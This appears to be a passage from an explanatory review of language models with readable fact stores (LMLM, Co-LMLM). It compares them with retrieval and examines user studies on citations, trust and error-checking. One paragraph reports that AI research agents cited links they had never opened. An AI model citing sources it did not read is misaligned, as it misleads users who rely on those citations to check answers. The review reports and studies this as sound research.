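Both results rest on strict assumptions. The bound on memorising applies to a model that must reproduce any database perfectly, even one without patterns. Real facts do have patterns, and when Houliston and colleagues made family members more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters for the same recall. The result for lookup assumes that questions follow fixed templates and fit into the model's context, and that the database returns the right value to every correct request. LMLMs don't meet that last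 condition, because their search is approximate. "Unbounded" also describes only the network, so the database must still store 31.2 bits per person, and rather more if the entries are text.

The proof also doesn't show that training would find such a network, so Houliston and colleagues trained very small ones. Models that answered from their weights needed about 8.1 extra parameters per fact to recall 95% of the facts. An average fact in this data contains 7.8 bits, so they stored roughly one bit per parameter. Models with a database stopped needing more parameters after about 1,000 facts. Below that number they memorised the database they were trained on, and above it they learned to write requests that worked on databases they had never seen.

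For obscure facts, an ordinary model of LMLM's size is probably limited more by too little repetition than by too little capacity. At two bits per parameter, 382 million parameters could store 764 million bits, or 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million triples in LMLM's database. That is enough to pick one value out of 16,000, so a good part of the database could fit if the weights held nothing else. But Zhao and colleagues trained for eight passes over Wikipedia, so a fact that appears once in the corpus gets eight exposures, far fewer than even the 100 at which storage halved. A database avoids this problem too, because a program can store a fact after reading it once.

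### Accuracy against models of the same size

Zhao and colleagues compared a 382-million-parameter LMLM with a matched ordinary model on FactScore, which measures the share of facts in biographies that are supported. The LMLM's store raised that share from 14.0% to 31.9%. The LMLM stated slightly more facts per biography (33.7 against 32.4), so its higher score didn't come from writing less. About two-thirds of its facts still had no support.

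The result on T-REx, the sentence-completion test, is less solid. The largest LMLM scored 58.1 and the ordinary model 52.0 when the right answer could appear anywhere in the first five words, but they scored 34.6 and 34.5 when only the first token counted. The three smaller LMLMs gained between 3.9 and 5.1 points on that stricter measure, so the lack of a clear gain may be specific to the largest one.

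Co-LMLM's gains are larger. The table shows models with about 360 million parameters that Feldman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, next to SmolLM2-1.7B, an openly released model that has nearly five times as many parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens.

| Test | Ordinary model | Rebuilt LMLM | Co-LMLM | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 45.1 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 24.0 |
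| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 2.1 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| Supported facts in biographies | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 17.5 |

SmolLM2-1.7B wins on TriviaQA and T-REx but loses badly on PopQA's obscure subjects and SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions. The exposure figures would predict this, because trillions of training tokens repeat well-known facts often enough for a model to memorise them but may include an obscure novelist's name only a handful of times.

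Readable memory seems to do little harm to general language ability. Feldman and colleagues averaged scores on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score 30.7. After training on web text, the ordinary model scored 55.0 and Co-LMLM scored 55.1. After training on Wikipedia alone, they scored 41.8 and 40.6. That 1.2-point gap is larger than the variation from changing the worked examples in the prompt, but the reported margins don't cover differences between training runs, so the gap might disappear in a second run. At 135 million parameters, the Wikipedia models were level. Any general penalty at these sizes is small, as it was for Steerling-8B's concept layer.

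Perplexity also improved, falling from 14.0 for the ordinary 360-million-parameter model to 10.5 for Co-LMLM on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. This measure slightly favors Co-LMLM, because the program performs a lookup wherever the annotated text has one, so the model doesn't have to predict when a lookup is needed. Feldman and colleagues therefore also computed a pessimistic version that includes the model's prediction of each lookup marker in the score, and Co-LMLM's perplexity was still lower.

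### An open-book exam

These comparisons are all uneven because both models are trained on the same text, but only one can access it at test time. The matched pairs show what a store adds to a network of a given size, but not whether a readable store is the best way to supply the facts.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking claim, that a model with 360 million parameters scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Feldman and colleagues used a version of SimpleQA designed to measure parametric knowledge, but their model had access to 240 million Wikipedia entries during the test. The commercial models would presumably do far better with a search engine.

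Counting only parameters also leaves out most of the system's size. At two bytes each, 360 million parameters take up 0.72 GB, while the compressed vectors for the Wikipedia store take up about 58 GB at 240 bytes per entry, excluding the text. A model with 29 billion parameters would fit in the same space, but that comparison wouldn't be fair either, because the larger model would need far more computation per token. It makes more sense to compare Co-LMLM with RAG, which gives an ordinary model the same kind of source through a search engine.

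### Against ordinary retrieval

Feldman and colleagues ran this comparison with a basic RAG system. It used BM25, an old word-matching formula, to find four 100-word passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. All four models have about 360 million parameters.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M with RAG | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary web-trained model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
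| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

With RAG, the off-the-shelf model SmolLM2-360M scores 15 points higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and 14 points lower on PopQA. But SmolLM2-360M was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and Co-LMLM on about 90 billion. When RAG is paired with an ordinary model trained on the same web text as Co-LMLM, its lead on TriviaQA shrinks to 5.6 points. Part of that gap comes from when the systems search, because RAG searches before every answer while Co-LMLM itself controls when it searches. When the researchers forced a lookup after each question, Co-LMLM scored 43.3, slightly more than the RAG system trained on the same text.

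Timing doesn't explain the gap on T-REx, where RAG leads by 32 points and forcing a lookup raises Co-LMLM only to 59.3. The test's statements are closely related to Wikipedia text, so a word search can probably find a passage that contains nearly the whole sentence, including the missing word. Such a passage gives the model much more information than a short phrase from the store.

Co-LMLM's wins on PopQA and SimpleQA are impressive, but the competing system used a weak search engine, and a modern retriever might close some of the gap. Developers may not have to choose between Co-LMLM and RAG, since adding RAG to Co-LMLM improved every score (last row of the table). But the combination is less transparent. With four passages in the input, a reader can no longer assume that a fact without a lookup came from the weights, or that a fact with a lookup came from the entry.

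The first LMLM paper also compared the LMLM with RAG, using GPT-2 models with 355 million parameters, but the RAG system was probably built on a model trained on different text from the LMLM. The "Standard" row in that comparison gives 15.2 for biographies and 28.4 for T-REx, which are exactly the scores that the paper's main table lists for OpenAI's off-the-shelf GPT-2. The ordinary model that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves scored 14.4 and 44.9. The RAG system scored 20.1 and 75.8, so the LMLM led by 3.8 points on biographies, with 23.9, and trailed by 17 points on T-REx. If so, neither gap comes from a matched comparison, although a RAG system built on the model with the higher T-REx score would be unlikely to do worse on that test.

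Retrieval doesn't help every model. *Mixture-of-Memories* reports that adding five Wikipedia passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on five question sets from 33.2 to 30.3 but raised Mistral 7B's from 32.1 to 33.4. On a question about who was originally cast as Indiana Jones, the search found a passage containing the words "originally was cast", and the system answered with an actor who had been cast in something else. Bad passages can do more damage to a model that already knows a lot, because it would have answered more questions correctly without them.

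### When to train and when to retrieve

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this trade-off systematically. They trained ordinary models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then let them retrieve passages from stores of up to 20 billion tokens. They fitted the perplexity of the correct answer with this formula:

$$L=P-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

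$P$ is the perplexity without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the improvement from retrieval. The model has $n$ billion parameters, the store has $r$ billion tokens, and $s$ is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each test. Retrieval helps small models more if $\delta$ is positive, and lightly trained models more if $\zeta$ is positive. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. On Natural Questions, a set of open factual questions, $\delta$ is about 0.6, so a model with 100 million parameters gains about $10^{0.6}\approx4$ times as much as one with a billion, given the same amount of training per parameter.

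Singh and colleagues then worked out how many training tokens a model would need to match the benefit of one token in the store. On Natural Questions, it would need 0.23 if it had been trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. Across all tests, the break-even point was about five tokens per parameter. A developer with a fixed amount of text therefore gains more by training on it up to that point and putting the rest in the store. For a model with 360 million parameters, that is 1.8 billion tokens. Co-LMLM trained on some 50 times as much, and SmolLM2-360M on more than 2,000 times as much, so both are well into the range where retrieval is the better use of text, partly because further training achieves so little by then.

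The store doesn't have to be huge or contain text that is new to the model. One stored token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement observed. For the three larger models, at least 72% of the benefit remained when the store contained only text from their own training data. Retrieval mostly helped these models use information already in their training data, which fits the idea that a few exposures to a fact encode it too weakly in the weights to be useful.

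On all six multiple-choice tests where the researchers could fit accuracy, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and more thoroughly trained models. The perplexity result for model size was the opposite, but the two are compatible because accuracy also depends on how probable the wrong answers are. A passage about Corsica might make both "Ajaccio", the right answer, and "Bastia" much more probable to a small model. Its perplexity on the right answer would fall sharply even if it still chose "Bastia".

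These experiments give limited guidance on whether to build a readable memory. Singh and colleagues couldn't fit a formula to accuracy on Natural Questions and SimpleQA because it hardly changed, and those are the tests most like the questions a store of facts is meant to answer. They also studied passages in the input, and nobody has fitted a comparable formula for models that learn lookups in pre-training.

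### Storage, added tokens and delay

Co-LMLM's largest store has 2.2 billion entries, each with a vector of 960 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors would take 8.4 terabytes. Feldman and colleagues compress each vector to 96 one-byte codes, which reduces the total to about 211 GB, not counting the phrases or the links to their sources. That fits in the memory of a large server but not of a laptop, even though the model itself is small enough to run on a phone.

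Co-LMLM's index is so big because it stores facts one by one. Singh and colleagues' 20-billion-token store has one vector per 900-token passage, so its codes take only about 3 GB, although the text can take another 80 GB. Co-LMLM needs roughly 15 times as much space for vectors per token of source text.

The index also needs upkeep. Co-LMLM computes its stored vectors itself, so fine-tuning the model changes its queries, which may then no longer match the old entries. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. The original LMLM avoids it by using a separate encoder for its written requests.

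Lookups lengthen the text that the model has to process. For an answer with $C$ ordinary tokens and $K$ lookups, where the average retrieved phrase has $L_a$ tokens and a written question would have $L_q$, the totals are

$$\text{Co-LMLM: } C+K(L_a+2)\qquad\text{LMLM-Asker: } C+K(L_q+L_a+3)$$

A 256-token biography with 20 lookups and three-token phrases comes to 356 tokens with Co-LMLM and 636 with LMLM-Asker, which writes a question of about 13 tokens for each lookup. RAG adds its tokens at the start, whatever the length of the answer. A single Co-LMLM lookup for Napoleon's birthplace would add about five tokens, while five RAG passages of 900 tokens fill the 4,096-token window of the models in Singh and colleagues' study. By that study's figures, about 44 million queries with a full window would use as much computation as training the 3-billion-parameter model did.

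Co-LMLM needs 2.2 milliseconds to form a query, and the search takes additional time. *Mixture-of-Memories* gives complete timings for other designs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Design | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32 ms | 53 |
| With RAG | 135 ms | 25 |
| Nearest-neighbour model | 130 ms | 9 |

A nearest-neighbour model searches at every token, and its speed implies that each search takes around 90 milliseconds. At that rate, searching at every token would add about 24 seconds to a 256-token biography, while looking up only the facts, with 20 lookups, would add less than two. This is only a rough guide to Co-LMLM, since the nearest-neighbour store had 50 million keys and search times depend heavily on hardware.

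Searching is hard to avoid when the store is large. KBLaM, a model that holds a whole knowledge base as vectors, instead attends to every entry for each question. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a model that looks up facts in its user's existing database, points out that KBLaM's approach works only for small knowledge bases.

### Knowledge that does not fit in an entry

A nearest-neighbour model stores contexts, each with the word that followed it. When it reaches "Napoleon was born in", it finds similar contexts and raises the probability of the words that followed them. Zhao and colleagues object that such models don't distinguish between kinds of knowledge, so they search the store for "was" and "in" just as they do for "Ajaccio". The method can also fail on comparisons, however fast the search is. If a user asks whether Napoleon was born farther south than Napoleon III, the next word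 should be "yes". But perhaps no document has ever made that comparison, and the nearest stored contexts may be other yes-or-no questions with unrelated answers.

An LMLM has an advantage here because it can fetch "Ajaccio" and "Paris" and then compare them. By design, the comparison still happens in the weights, as do other skills that are hard to write down as a list of facts, such as simplifying a fraction or recognizing sarcasm. Zhao and colleagues say that their triples capture only a subset of factual knowledge, and that RAG is better suited to long or unstructured material and multi-step questions. Houliston and colleagues add that the boundary between facts to store and consequences to work out is unclear in some fields. A mathematical theorem, for example, could count as a fact or as something the model should derive from the axioms.

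Weights may be a better place than a database for knowledge that has regular patterns. A model that has learned how French surnames usually sound can apply the pattern to a name it has never seen, while a database would need an entry for each name. But this makes the model less transparent, because inspecting the store doesn't reveal what the weights have learned. Someone could read all 2.2 billion phrases in the store without finding out how the model decides that one event caused another.

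The evidence suggests that models answer questions combining several facts more accurately when those facts are in the text. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large models on chains of facts from Wikidata, with written-out reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, the three main models combined up to three of them correctly at least 94% of the time. When the models had to recall the facts, their accuracy was 37–64% for chains of two and at most 12% for chains of four, even though they knew every fact separately. A store that inserts facts into the text might therefore help with reasoning as well as recall. It wouldn't solve the problem, because with chains of six, one model fell to 29% and the other two to chance even when the prompt contained all the facts.

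Short entries can also be easier to combine than one long document. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a system that fetched separately stored facts answered 15 of 19 two-step questions about drugs. The same model answered 6 correctly when its prompt contained all 500 facts, and none without the facts. The system's four failures came from splitting the question into the wrong steps. A test of 19 questions is barely more than a demonstration, but the result agrees with the edited-facts test, in which an LMLM answered most multi-step questions by chaining lookups.

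### Small models and large ones

The largest LMLMs have fewer than 400 million parameters, about a twentieth of Steerling-8B's size. The models in *ImplicitHop* have up to 2.8 trillion, more than 7,000 times as many as the largest LMLMs. Feldman and colleagues fairly describe their own experiments as modest in scale.

The gain in accuracy may shrink as models grow. Without a store, LLaMA 2 7B wrote biographies in which 34.0% of the facts were supported, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 40.3%, compared with 31.9% for the largest LMLM. At two bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could hold 5.6 trillion bits, so leading models are unlikely to run out of room for well-known facts. Size helps less with rare facts, because a bigger network doesn't make them appear more often in the training text. Increasing SmolLM2 from 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters raised its score from 25.4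 to 45.1 on TriviaQA, but only from 22.7 to 24.0 on PopQA.

Larger models might also use a store better, as they did in Singh and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. A useful next experiment would be to train an LMLM with a few billion parameters and an ordinary model on the same text, and to give the ordinary model a modern search engine over that text. The results would show accuracy separately for common and rare facts, along with the time and storage each system needed.

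## Whether readable sources help people check answers

The papers on ExplicitLM, LMLM and Co-LMLM measure how well the models answer but don't examine what people do with the memory entries. Guide Labs' human raters judged whether Steerling-8B's concept labels suited a text, not whether the labels helped anyone catch a wrong answer. The evidence about users therefore comes from studies of chatbots and search engines that show citations, retrieved passages or written explanations, and only some of it applies to readable memory.

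Researchers have measured four outcomes: how strongly people say they believe an answer (trust), how often they look at the source (willingness to check), how long a check takes, and how well people then tell right answers from wrong ones. A gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, if a display persuaded everyone to believe every answer, trust would rise and checking would take no time, but nobody would catch an error.

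### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own, read short answers from ChatGPT and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. The citations were small numerals that showed a web address when participants hovered over them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

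Even the relevant citations were post-rationalised, because ChatGPT wrote its answer without the cited pages, and a program then searched Google for that answer and attached the top results.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, since their test statistic implies that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

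Participants rested the mouse on a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. In the other 90%, they couldn't have known whether the link was relevant, so it is odd that random citations did worse at all. The difference might come from those few checks, from people who spotted one bad link and grew wary of the rest, or from chance differences between the groups. When people looked at a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The benefit of random citations therefore seems to disappear when people check them, although people who check may be less trusting to begin with.

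Ding and colleagues didn't record which answers were correct, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake. But it does suggest a risk for readable memory, because a database entry beside an answer might make people trust the answer more even if the entry is irrelevant, and most people wouldn't look closely enough to notice.

Linking individual claims to evidence may have the opposite effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that does this for an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with a baseline. Their reliance on the model's answers did not change significantly, and *PaperTrail* suggests that time pressure kept several of them from editing much. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate change in behavior. Still, an LMLM's log resembles this interface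 more than it resembles Ding and colleagues' numerals, because it attaches an entry to each fact the model looked up and shows which facts have no entry.

### How often people look

The best field data come from Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google places above some search results. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages.

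People who saw a summary also clicked on ordinary results less often (in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and stopped browsing more often (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The 1% figure for clicks on cited links may be slightly too low, because the study counted only the first three links and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches need no checking. But even if every click on an ordinary result was an attempt to check the summary, people tried to check it by opening a page in only about 9% of visits.

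People look at references more often when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students still hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot whose references had scored poorly for accuracy. Twelve students are too few to rank nine chatbots, but the general level of reference use fits the other studies.

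The highest rate comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they gave 308 people hard factual questions and told them they could open the sources but not run their own searches.

| Situation | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | A click on one of three cited links | About 1% of visits |
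| Own questions to a chatbot (Ding and colleagues) | Resting the mouse on a citation | 10% of cited answers |
| Judging chatbot answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | A click on a reference | At most about 12% |
| Hard questions, no other search allowed (Kim and colleagues) | A click on at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |

These rates measure different things, so the exact ratios mean little. Individual habits also matter a lot. In the last experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time they could.

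Surveys give higher figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one in which a little under a third of users said they verify AI-generated content. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say in a survey that they verify answers.

There is some evidence that people learn to check sources. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant whose citations open a card with a supporting excerpt and a link to the paper. Users engaged more with the citations as they gained experience. Part of this increase could be selection, since people who find citations useful are probably more likely to keep using the tool. Asta's users are also looking for research papers, so they have more reason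 to open a source than someone who wants to know an emperor's birthplace. But a readable memory could show something similar to Asta's card, a short piece of text with a link to its source.

People also want citations for some claims more than others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, had 402 annotators choose which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. Annotators chose medical sentences between 57% and 76% of the time, depending on the category of the other sentence. They chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time, but sentences with people's names only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. An LMLM typically looks up names, dates and quantities, so its entries would cover some of what people say they want sourced. However, people who want a citation may not open it.

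When a reader opens a page that an AI system cited, the system itself may never have opened it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that two AI research agents built on OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the model and the test, and took the rest from search results. An LMLM, by contrast, has at least received the entry that the reader is shown.

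### Sources when the answer is wrong

Kim and colleagues' experiment is the most useful here because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave the wrong answer to half the questions, and nobody told the participants this. Participants saw Theta's answers alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

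| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10, as a useful aid should. But even with sources, participants did barely better than chance.

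Sources improved participants' judgment a little but raised their confidence more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without support, participants rated their confidence in their own answer at 4.92 out of 7. When it gave a wrong answer with sources, they rated their confidence at 5.43, although more than two-thirds of them had accepted the false answer.

Opening a source helped only modestly. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They took about twice as long (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). They still went along with the false answer 63% of the time, even though the links were real and the pages mostly accurate.

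The question about Brazil suggests one reason. The links led to whole pages of population statistics, so to check the answer, a participant had to find the populations of Brazil and South America and divide one by the other. A readable memory could save them the search by showing both numbers.

Kim and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this would help. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given for Brazil and the continent, about 213 million and 430 million, make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Because only three questions had contradictions, something else about them may account for part of the difference. If the effect is real, showing people the facts helps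 some of them notice an error, but most still miss it.

The same would probably apply to mismatches in an LMLM's log, such as the football club's name returned by a lookup for a year. Such a mismatch would give a careful reader reason to be suspicious, but Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that most readers would accept the answer anyway.

### Passages compared with a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to check facts, such as where a study took place or what threatens a species, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each participant marked 15 facts as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the facts were plausible false versions that the researchers had generated and edited to match the true ones in style. For example, they changed a study in Scotland to a study in Alberta.

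A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, as ranked by BM25. The last third saw an explanation written by a language model.

Irons and colleagues report that participants took 45.8 seconds per fact with the article, 33.0 with the passages and 25.4 with the explanation. Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not significant. The explanation therefore appears to have saved the most time with little loss of accuracy.

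Overall accuracy is misleading here, because someone who accepted every fact without reading anything would score 70%. The published averages make it possible to work out what happened to the wrong facts. Let $a$ be the share of right facts that people accept and $w$ the share of wrong facts that they accept. Then

$$\text{acceptance}=0.7a+0.3w,\qquad \text{accuracy}=0.7a+0.3(1-w)$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

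$$w=\frac{\text{acceptance}-\text{accuracy}+0.3}{0.6}$$

People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of all facts, so $w=(0.865-0.808+0.3)/0.6\approx0.6$. They missed about 60% of the errors.

| Support | Seconds per fact | Facts accepted | Wrong facts caught | Right facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
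| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns are estimates that assume exactly 30% of the facts were wrong, but they agree with Irons and colleagues' finding that people with the explanation were much worse at spotting wrong facts. If half the facts had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with the article or the passages and 69% with the explanation.

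The explanation also had an unfair influence because participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants' reliance on it was partly reasonable given what they had been told, and an AI that really did check might cause less harm. The result is still relevant because a chatbot that explains its own answer is also defending it.

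People took 28% less time with passages than with the whole article and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected more true facts, possibly because the three paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. When the fact was a single location or technology, people were about equally accurate with the article, the passages, and the explanation. For lists and summaries, they judged better with the article than with the explanation, and perhaps than with the passages, though that second difference could be due to chance.

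This is encouraging for readable memory, because places and dates are the kind of facts an LMLM stores. But the passages were paragraphs that showed the fact in context, whereas a Co-LMLM entry may be a single name.

Irons and colleagues also dropped data from participants who hardly used the support and recruited replacements. Their results therefore measure how well people check once they look, but not how many would look. The share of errors caught is the product of these two rates. Suppose 1,000 wrong answers reached people who looked at the support as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants did, and who caught errors as well as the group with passages. They would look at the support for about 98 answers and catch about 79 errors. Perfect passages would raise the number caught to 98, while getting people to look twice as often would raise it to about 158. This is only a rough guide,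 because the rates come from very different settings and people may look more often when an answer seems wrong. Still, it suggests that designers would gain more from getting people to look at the support than from improving it.

### When an explanation helps a decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify, which would explain why sources and explanations have such different effects.

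Many explanations describe how a model reached its answer rather than giving readers a source to check it against. If a model labels a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it, a reader learns that "wowed" influenced the answer. The reader still has to either trust that the critic liked the film or read the review to check, just as they would without the highlights.

An answer about a maze, by contrast, is easy to check. If an AI says that a path to the exit exists and draws it, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes seconds, even though finding the path may take minutes. Fok and Weld compare this to a well-known class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm.

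They are interested in complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, the person alone is right with probability $h$, and the explanation always reveals whether the AI is right. The person accepts the right answers and works out the others, so together they are right with probability

$$p+(1-p)h$$

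In Fok and Weld's example, even an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, because its advice is easy to check. The calculation assumes that every check succeeds, but Kim and colleagues' participants were far less reliable at checking.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They found no such gain in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three there was a gain, but there was also a gain when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

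This striking pattern would be more convincing if independent judges who didn't know the results had decided which explanations allowed verification. Fok and Weld made those decisions themselves, after the results had been published. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, whereas most of the failures involved predictions that no explanation could verify, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The type of task may therefore explain much of the difference.

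The later experiments fit the argument reasonably well. Links and passages let people check answers, and people became better or faster at rejecting wrong ones, while explanations mostly gave them a reason to agree. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, recommends Fok and Weld's approach but advises designers to test any attempt to reduce over-reliance with users, because it can backfire.

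Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. By that standard, built-in interpretability can be less useful than a post-rationalised citation. A reader can confirm that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio from a good biography, even if the model cited it only to justify an answer it had already produced. A bare LMLM entry may be perfectly faithful, but it only repeats the answer, so the reader can't use it to verify that the answer is correct.

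Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can teach people over time what a system is good at and can help developers find faults. Someone who maintains a store of facts needs to know which entry produced a wrong answer, but the person who asked the question usually just needs to know whether the answer is right.

### "Bob Woodward"

Fok and Weld expect a piece of text to be enough to check an answer mainly when the question is factual. In their example, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and a highlighted sentence from a biography says he was born in Ulm. The sentence includes the person, the relation and the place, so a reader can check the answer by reading it, if the source is trustworthy.

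A Co-LMLM entry often lacks the first two. Feldman and colleagues asked for the author of *Rage*, a title that several books share. The model wrote "The author of the book is" and completed the sentence by retrieving "Bob Woodward" instead of the expected Jonathan Kellerman. Anyone can read the entry, but it doesn't mention a book, and the model's sentence doesn't include the title.

This brevity is deliberate. Annotators were told to choose the narrowest phrase that answers the question, and to widen it only if it would be ambiguous by itself. "Paris" is clear enough alone, whereas "25" has to be widened to "25 medals in total". By the same rule, "Bob Woodward" can stand alone because it is clear who he is, but the entry then omits the rest of the sentence, which explains his connection to *Rage*.

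In another example from Feldman and colleagues, the model was asked who wrote *Smoke*. It looked up "Lisa Unger" and gave that name, which was the expected answer. Both logs contain a plausible author's name followed by the same name in the answer, so a reader who saw only the logs could not tell which answer the test had marked wrong.

More context would help, though each addition answers a different doubt.

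| What the reader sees | What the reader can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob Woodward" | The answer repeats the entry | Whether the entry is about any book called *Rage* |
| The entry with a question, such as "Who wrote *Rage*?" | The entry is about something called *Rage* | Which *Rage*, and whether the claim is true |
| The entry in its original sentence, with a link | Which *Rage* the source describes | Whether other books share the title |
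| All the books called *Rage*, with their authors | The question has several answers | Which book the user meant |

Co-LMLM could already support the display in the table's third row, because each entry links to the document it came from. This is roughly what Irons and colleagues' passages provided, and by Fok and Weld's argument it should be the first display in the table that makes checking much easier. It would also let readers judge the source, which matters because most of the largest store comes from general web pages, and whether to trust a highlighted sentence depends on where it comes from.

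Even a perfect source showing that Woodward wrote *Rage* wouldn't reveal that Kellerman also wrote a book with that title. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in the maze example. A drawn path can prove that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. They also imagine having to find the closest of three exits. Showing the shortest path to one exit wouldn't help much, and they expect that people would need to see the paths to all three. They haven't tested this, but the reasoning applies to *Rage*. A source can confirm that Woodward wrote a book with that title, but finding out whether he is the only possible answer requires a search for others.

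Bare entries help readers more when an answer is badly wrong. For the film *The Photo*, Co-LMLM retrieved phrases about a photographic magazine, which would give a reader good reason to doubt the answer even without a source. Errors like "Bob Woodward", a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, are harder to catch.

Printing the entry and its sentence inside the answer would also remove the need to click, which few people do. It is unknown whether they would read the sentence. A study could test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from Co-LMLM with the bare entry, the entry in its sentence, or only a link, without telling them to check. The Google data suggest that telling people to check would change the result more than the display does.

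A reader who caught the mistake about *Rage* also wouldn't know how to repair the store. Woodward did write a book called *Rage*, so the entry is true and an editor has no reason to change it. The better response would have been to list the authors or ask the user which book they meant.
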